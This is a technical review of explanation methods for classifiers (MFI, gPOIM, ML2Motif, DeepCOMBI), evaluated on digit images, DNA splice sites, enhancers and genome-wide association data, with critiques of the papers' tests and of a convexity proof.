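For the image experiments, Vidovic and colleagues returned to the task of telling 3s from 8s in the USPS digits and trained two classifiers. One was an SVM with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel, which treats two images as similar if their pixel values are close. The other was a small convolutional neural network with ten filters of 8 by 4 pixels, a pooling layer, a layer of 100 units and two outputs. For both classifiers, kernel MFI gave high importance to the pixels that close the gaps of a 3 and turn it into an 8.

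In 2015 the evidence for such a result was purely visual. In 2016 Vidovic and colleagues added a test called Most Relevant First, from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015). They blurred pixels one by one, either starting with those MFI ranked highest or in random order, and measured how well the classifier still performed. If the ranking is right, performance should fall faster with the MFI order, and it clearly did for both classifiers.

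This improves on looking at pictures because the test measures how the classifier responds when the input is changed. It can expose a pixel like B in the example above, which correlates with the score but has no influence on it, because blurring B would leave the performance unchanged.

However, the only comparison is with random order, which is easy to beat. Suppose 20 of the 256 pixels matter. After 20 steps, a random order has blurred between one and two of them on average, while a mediocre ranking with only half of them in its top 20 has blurred ten. Many pixels near the edge of a digit image are almost always background, so a ranking could do well merely by avoiding them. Ranking pixels by the difference between the average 3 and the average 8, a comparison also missing in 2015, would probably pass the test too.

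Comparing MFI with other explanation methods would have been a more demanding test. Müller had co-authored two of them, a method based on the gradient of the classifier's output (2010) and layer-wise relevance propagation (2015), which passes the output back through a network to the pixels. The experiment supports the conclusion that MFI finds some of the pixels the classifiers rely on, but it does not show whether MFI finds them better than the alternatives.

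### Explaining right and wrong decisions

The instance-based examples are the most informative part of the paper because they include misclassifications. Vidovic and colleagues explained the SVM's decisions on five USPS test images. The SVM had classified only the first two correctly. The highlighted pixels again lay on the strokes that separate an 8 from a 3. In the other three images, these pixels were blank and the SVM classified the digit as a 3. The blank pixels are therefore a plausible reason for the errors, but Vidovic and colleagues did not fill them in to see whether the decision would change.

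For DNA they trained an SVM with the WD kernel on artificial sequences. Those in the positive class contained two motifs, GGCCGTAAA from position 11 and TTTCACGTTGA from position 24. They then explained one test sequence for each possible outcome:

| Outcome | What the explanation showed |
|---|---|
| Correctly positive | Strong evidence at the letters of both motifs |
| Correctly negative | No clear motif, so the SVM assigned the negative class |
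| Wrongly negative | Motifs too noisy for the SVM to recognise |
| Wrongly positive | Strong evidence at a single motif, which was enough for a positive decision |

Unlike an accuracy figure, the false positive shows that the SVM had not learned that a positive sequence needs both motifs. A weighted sum can express this rule if neither motif alone raises the score above the threshold but both together do. However, training encourages such weights only if some negative examples contain just one motif, and the paper does not say whether any did.

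The experimenters had planted the motifs and so knew which letters to expect, which makes this stronger evidence than the digits. But they showed only four sequences, with no score or count over the whole test set. For this classifier, exact POIMs would also have given the same explanations without sampling, so the example does not test MFI where it is most needed.

### Later tests of explanations

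According to BIFOLD, Höhne has led her own research group on explainable AI since February 2020. In 2022 she, Anna Hedström, Leander Weber and others released Quantus, a toolkit for testing explanations. Quantus sorts its tests into six groups, and perturbation tests like the one from 2016 fall under faithfulness.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, examined the reliability of tests for explanations. One was Pixel-Flipping, which replaces the pixels of a single image in order of relevance and records how fast the score falls. They added slight noise to the images or the network and checked whether each test still ranked three explanation methods in the same order. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, Pixel-Flipping preserved about 71 percent of the ranks. Faithfulness Correlation, which masks random sets of pixels, preserved about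 34 percent, roughly what shuffling the three methods would give. Earlier studies they cite found that rankings can also change with the replacement value, for example when black pixels are used instead of random ones. The 2016 paper used only one explanation method and one kind of blurring, so neither problem could have appeared in it.

A 2025 paper from the group, *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, describes current evaluation methods as fragmented and hard to calibrate, and combines perturbation tests into a single criterion. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

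Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoided perturbation tests. Their method samples many versions of a network and produces a distribution of explanations for each image, whereas existing perturbation tests are designed for a single explanation. They instead measured how much of the relevance fell on the object in the image. This measure has the same weakness as the 2015 comparison with JASPAR, because a classifier may rely on something other than the expected feature. They confirmed that one network recognised horses partly by photographers' watermarks, so a faithful explanation of that network would score badly.

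The connection to the early papers is mainly thematic and biographical. The 2023 study cites none of the 2015–2017 work. Bykov and colleagues, who include Müller and Kloft, cite *Opening the Black Box* and the MFI paper, but only in passing. They cite the first for the term "black box" and the second in a list of methods that explain single decisions.

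## ML2Motif and the extension to neural networks, 2017

By 2016, one method could fit motifs but only for an SVM with a WD kernel, and another could measure importance for any classifier but returned long tables of k-mers. Vidovic and colleagues combined them in *ML2Motif*, published in PLOS ONE in 2017. They first used sampling to estimate plain MFI, renamed gPOIM, which is the average score of random sequences with a given k-mer at a given position. They then searched for the PWM that best matched these averages. Neither step requires the classifier's weights, so the procedure can also extract motifs from a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters along the sequence.

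### A simpler fit

In the 2015 fit, the optimiser adjusted each motif's PWM, starting position μ, spread σ and overall weight λ. In 2017 it adjusts only the PWM. The user reads the motif's start and length off the differential POIM, and both stay fixed. Vidovic and colleagues drop σ because in most applications it is far below 1, so the motif effectively has a single starting position. The new objective also has no λ.

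The fit still cuts the motif into short overlapping pieces, but the matrix R is much simpler. Each entry is the probability of a k-mer under the matching columns of the PWM, or zero outside the motif. For example, if the PWM for CAG from the first section starts at position 10 and is cut into two-letter pieces, R is 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49 for CA at position 10, 0.49 for AG at position 11, and 0.1 · 0.7 = 0.07 for TA at position 10. The optimiser minimises half the sum of the squared differences between R and the gPOIM values S.

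The drawback of this simplification is that the new R, unlike the 2015 version, leaves out the importance that overlapping k-mers add to each other, so the PWM has to account for those contributions.

Without λ, the result also depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. Suppose the fit uses single letters and the importances at one position are 0.3 for A and 0.1 for each of the others. The best column then has 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others. Tripling all scores doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but the best column becomes 0.7 for A and 0.1 for each of the others. Vidovic and colleagues describe no step that rescales the scores, so the probabilities in an extracted motif are again less reliable than its letters.

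### Sampled and exact importance

To test the sampling, the team planted CCTATA at position 11 of random 30-letter sequences, trained an SVM and compared gPOIM with the exact POIM. They measured the difference with the Frobenius distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding entries. Over 25 repetitions, 1,000 samples were enough on average to bring the distance below 10⁻³.

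This number is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the scale of the scores. Of 1,000 random sequences, about 250 have a particular letter at a particular position. Even for single letters, the sampling errors in all 120 entries should add up to a distance of about 0.6 standard deviations of the score. A distance as small as 10⁻³ suggests that the team rescaled the matrices or averaged over the entries. They also report an accuracy of 10⁻⁴ after 25 seconds. In the text this is the distance to the exact POIM, but in the figure caption it is the distance between consecutive results, which shows only that the estimate has stopped changing.

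Anyone reimplementing gPOIM also needs to correct the formula that turns the sampled products into conditional averages. The printed factor is the number of samples without the k-mer, but it should be the total number of samples divided by the number that contain the k-mer.

The extracted motifs are better evidence that sampling works. Vidovic and colleagues repeated the mutation test from 2015, and the SVM's motifs had practically the same MRQ whether they came from gPOIM or from the exact POIM. Motifs from a convolutional network scored higher. The scores dropped at mutation levels above 60 percent, which the team attributes to all motifs being equally probable at 66.6 percent. With four letters, however, this happens at 75 percent. At 66.6 percent the original letter still has a probability of 0.33, against 0.22 for each of the others, so the explanation doesn't resolve the inconsistency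 in the 2015 mutation test.

The new fit also recovered a planted 50-letter motif and two overlapping motifs that, as in 2015, had different letters at every shared position.

### The convexity theorem

The 2015 objective could have many local minima, so a poor starting table could lead to a poor motif. A convex objective's value halfway between two tables is never above the average of its values at the two tables, so every local minimum is also a global one and this problem doesn't arise. Vidovic and colleagues present two theorems to show that the new objective is convex.

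According to the first, adding a constant c to every entry of S does not change the best PWM, so subtracting the average score, as POIMs do, makes no difference. The conclusion is correct and can be proved briefly without assuming convexity. Each column of a PWM adds up to 1, so the entries of R at each position of the motif also add up to 1. Adding c therefore changes the objective by the same amount for every PWM.

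According to the second theorem, the objective is convex if c is large enough. If the smallest entry of S is 0, c has to be at least 1. But a constant that shifts the objective equally for all PWMs cannot make a non-convex function convex.

The error is in how the proof treats mixtures of PWMs. Mixing two PWMs half and half averages their columns. The proof relies on the probability of each k-mer being averaged too, which fails because these probabilities are products of column entries. For example, mixing a PWM that gives AA a probability of 1 with one that gives TT a probability of 1 produces a PWM that gives AA a probability of 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 and AT the same. The proof requires 0.5 for AA and 0 for AT.

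A counterexample that is not in the paper shows that the theorem itself is false. It has a two-letter motif at one position and a target that is 1 for AA and TT and 0 for the other 14 pairs.

| PWM | Objective with c = 0 | Objective with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of AA | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Certain of TT | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Halfway between them | 0.625 | 9.625 |

For a convex objective, the value in the last row could not exceed those above it. If the target for TT rises to 1.1, TT becomes the better solution, with an objective value of 0.505 against 0.605 for AA. But every small change to the AA table makes the objective worse, so an optimiser that starts near AA stays there. The starting table can still determine the result. With pieces of a single letter, R would contain no products and the objective would be convex, but the fit would lose the information in pairs and triples.

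The claim that the new fit is more reliable thus depends on the experiments.

### Splice sites again

Vidovic and colleagues returned to human splice sites, this time with windows of 141 letters, a quarter of them true sites. They searched for a motif of 20 letters from position 46 and compared it with the JASPAR motif. The table gives the average MRQ over ten repetitions, multiplied by 100:

| Sequences | MEME | SVM, 2015 fit | SVM, new fit | SVM, gPOIM and new fit | Network, gPOIM and new fit |
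|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 89.31 | 97.79 | 98.77 | 98.97 | 98.94 |
| 600 | 90.02 | 97.91 | 99.16 | 99.18 | 99.17 |
| 1,200 | 92.66 | 97.49 | 99.36 | 99.25 | 99.32 |
| 2,400 | 93.18 | 97.61 | 99.37 | 99.38 | 99.37 |
| 6,000 | 94.70 | 97.91 | 99.42 | 99.45 | 99.44 |
| 30,000 | did not finish | 97.05 | 99.39 | 99.54 | 99.56 |

The third and fourth columns use the same SVM and the same exact POIM, so they differ only in the fit. The new fit scores one to two points higher at every size. Its results also vary less, clearly so at 300, 2,400 and 6,000 sequences but only slightly at 1,200 and 30,000. At 300 sequences, the standard deviation fell from 0.37 to 0.17. Convexity can't explain the improvement, because the objective isn't convex. One possible reason is that the new fit has fewer free parameters. It can't move or blur the motif, so it has fewer ways to go wrong. Vidovic and colleagues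 did not test the changes one at a time.

The sampled gPOIM does as well as the exact POIM, which supports using 1,000 samples. The network's motifs are as good as the SVM's, so the method carries over to a neural network. The network's filters can recognise a pattern at different positions, but that ability is of little advantage here because the splice site is at the same position in every window.

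The reservations about the 2015 comparison, which included MEME but not a simple letter count, also apply to these scores. MEME's score of 89.31 at 300 sequences is exactly the score that *Opening the Black Box* gives for a completely random sequence, and the 2017 paper does not explain the match. The fixed letters A and G must have entered the fits somehow, because flat columns at those two positions would limit a 20-letter motif to about 96.25. The team inserted the letters by hand in 2015 and does not report whether it did so again in 2017.

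Below 6,000 sequences, MEME's scores varied widely, with standard deviations between 2.86 and 5.27. On 30,000 sequences, it had not finished after 20 hours. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes MEME's running time as quadratic, so going from 6,000 to 30,000 sequences would multiply it by about 25. Faster programs exist, including STREME and EXTREME, so the result counts against MEME but not against motif search in general.

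### Enhancers and the letter G

The last experiment, on enhancers, had no known motif to compare with. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that bind proteins to increase the activity of genes, often from a distance. Vidovic and colleagues used a public collection of 1,484 enhancers, half of them strong and half weak, and 1,484 non-enhancers, each 200 letters long. The baseline was iEnhancer-2L, the classifier that came with the collection.

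In five-fold cross-validation, an SVM with a WD kernel had a reported accuracy of 95 percent in separating enhancers from non-enhancers, compared with 76.89 percent for iEnhancer-2L. In separating strong from weak enhancers, the reported accuracies were 90 and 61.93 percent. However, a figure caption gives the 95 percent as an AUC and lists 85 percent for iEnhancer-2L. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen enhancer scores higher than a randomly chosen non-enhancer, and it is usually higher than the accuracy. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 85 percent corresponds to an accuracy of about 77 percent, which matches the accuracy reported for iEnhancer-2L. An AUC of 95 percent would correspond to about 88 percent. The SVM's 95 percent is therefore probably an AUC, in which case comparing it with 76.89 percent overstates the SVM's lead.

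Most later networks also scored lower than the SVM on the same collection, although most of these results come from a separate test set of 400 sequences. *DeepDualEnhancer* reached 82.0 percent accuracy and an AUC of 86.6 percent in 2024, the best values in a comparison with 21 earlier methods. In *DeepEnhancerPPO*, Mu, Huang and colleagues (2024) report 85.19 percent on sequences held back from training. The exception is the network that Yao, Xie and colleagues (2024) present in *CapsEnhancer*, with 94.5 percent. An SVM that outperformed most of these networks in 2017 would be remarkable. Cross-validation may have raised its score, because the training and test parts could contain related sequences. According to *Utilizing a deep learning model based on BERT for identifying enhancers*, the filter removed only sequences that were at least 80 percent similar.

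The SVM's explanations highlighted G almost exclusively. ML2Motif extracted three motifs, 57, 30 and 8 letters long, all consisting mainly of G. When the team ranked test sequences by these motifs alone, two were enough to beat the baseline. They concluded that runs of G "are the key for understanding enhancers".

The ranking doesn't support a conclusion about runs. If every column of a PWM gives G the same high probability and the other letters equal low ones, the probability of a string depends only on how many Gs it contains, so ranking by such a motif amounts to counting Gs in a window, whether or not they form a run. Yao and colleagues found that enhancers in this collection contain more G and C than non-enhancers, and strong enhancers more than weak ones. That explains much of the result without any specific motif. It doesn't explain why C played so small a part, since every G on one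 strand of DNA pairs with a C on the other. Comparing the motifs with a plain count of G, or shuffling the letters within each sequence, would have tested the claim.

Patterns in this collection also may not hold for other enhancers. *Genomic language model for predicting enhancers and their allele-specific activity* applied three later iEnhancer tools to other enhancer data, and the tools' predictions correlated only weakly with the true labels.

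The enhancer study also falls outside the limits that Vidovic and colleagues state for their method. The motif fit assumes that all sequences have the same length and that motifs keep their shape and position. In the enhancer data, importance was spread over the whole sequence, and the team suggested that the motifs might move. They also note that gPOIM ignores non-linear correlations between features and needs more samples as the problem becomes more complex.

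### DeepCOMBI

Höhne's staff page at ATB, *Prof. Dr. Marina Höhne*, lists two later genomics papers. One, from 2019, is about clustering single-cell RNA data. The other, *DeepCOMBI* (2021), by Mieth, Rozier and colleagues including Höhne, Görnitz and Müller, is closer to the earlier work because it also uses explanations of a classifier to find out which parts of the genome matter. *DeepCOMBI* applies this idea to genome-wide association studies, which compare people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of single-letter variants, called SNPs. The standard analysis tests each SNP separately, so it has to correct for a very large number of tests and can overlook combined effects.

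DeepCOMBI trains a neural network to predict from a person's SNPs whether they have the disease. It then explains each prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation, averages each SNP's relevance over all people and keeps the 200 highest-ranking SNPs per chromosome. Only these SNPs go through an ordinary statistical test for association with the disease, with a threshold set by repeated runs on shuffled disease labels. An older version, COMBI, selected SNPs using the weights of a linear SVM.

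The team applied all three approaches to a 2007 British study of seven diseases and checked which associations later studies had replicated:

| Method | Associations found | Replicated | Share replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard testing | 68 | 33 | 49% |
| COMBI | 53 | 31 | 58% |
| DeepCOMBI | 39 | 31 | 79% |

DeepCOMBI thus produced fewer unconfirmed associations than COMBI, but no more confirmed ones. Eight of its 39 findings had missed the standard threshold, and later studies confirmed six of those. The other two, one for hypertension and one for type 1 diabetes, were new. The comparison slightly favours DeepCOMBI because the team chose some of its settings using results for Crohn's disease on chromosome 3, which were part of the evaluation.

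Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2026) tested DeepCOMBI independently in *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*. They used real genotypes from Estonia to simulate diseases with 100 or 1,000 causal SNPs. DeepCOMBI and ordinary logistic regression found the largest shares of the causal SNPs, but a method based on integrated gradients, another way of explaining a network, generally had fewer false positives. DeepCOMBI found no more of the interacting SNPs than logistic regression did, although interactions are a main reason for using a neural network. The test left out DeepCOMBI's own threshold because it would have taken too much computation. Yelmen and colleagues also criticise the method for handling one chromosome at a time, needing manual tuning and still testing SNPs separately in the end.

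### Motif extraction since 2017

The motif methods have had little visible uptake. *Deep Motif* (2016), an early attempt to visualise the motifs in a neural network, cites *Opening the Black Box*. Korea University's research portal lists four Scopus citations for the *SVM2Motif* paper.

Most later methods don't assume that motifs have fixed positions. *DeepTCR is a deep learning framework for revealing sequence concepts*, which covers immune-cell receptors, records where in each sequence a network's filters respond most strongly and extracts the motifs from those places. *Convolutional Motif Kernel Networks* (2021) learns the motifs and their positions as model weights, so they don't need to be fitted separately, and its kernel tolerates small shifts in position.

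For large networks, a common approach starts from explanations of single sequences. TF-MoDISco cuts out the stretches with high importance scores, aligns similar ones and averages them into motifs. ML2Motif works in the reverse order, averaging over random sequences before looking for a motif. Because TF-MoDISco aligns the stretches, a motif may occur anywhere in a sequence. Another approach fits a simple, readable surrogate model to a network's outputs for many altered versions of a sequence. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) cites work on both approaches, along with corrections for errors in gradient-based scores.

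The technique closest to a POIM is global importance analysis. It writes a chosen pattern into many background sequences and averages the change in the network's output. Every sample then contains the pattern, which avoids gPOIM's difficulty with long k-mers. But the user has to supply the pattern, so the technique can test candidate motifs but not discover them.

Later work has studied interactions between motifs, which ML2Motif could not capture. *BaGGLS* (2025) scans sequences for known motifs, averages the absolute values of a network's importance scores at each match and uses a regression to estimate which motifs matter alone or together. Its synthetic test data included a two-part motif whose parts had to appear in a specific order and at a specific spacing.

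SVMs also remain in use for DNA. *mLS-GKM* (2026) extends them to more than two classes with a kernel that counts k-mers with gaps. In a synthetic test with three classes, the workflow recovered all three planted motifs.

Comparing motifs with JASPAR is still a common check and has the same weakness as in 2015. *DeepVRegulome* (2025) extracted motifs from several hundred fine-tuned DNA language models. For 153 of the models, the motifs significantly resembled a JASPAR entry for a protein other than the one the model was meant to recognise. A match with some known motif is therefore easy to obtain and is weak evidence that the explanation is right. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers who work with genomic models to stop evaluating interpretability methods by anecdote.
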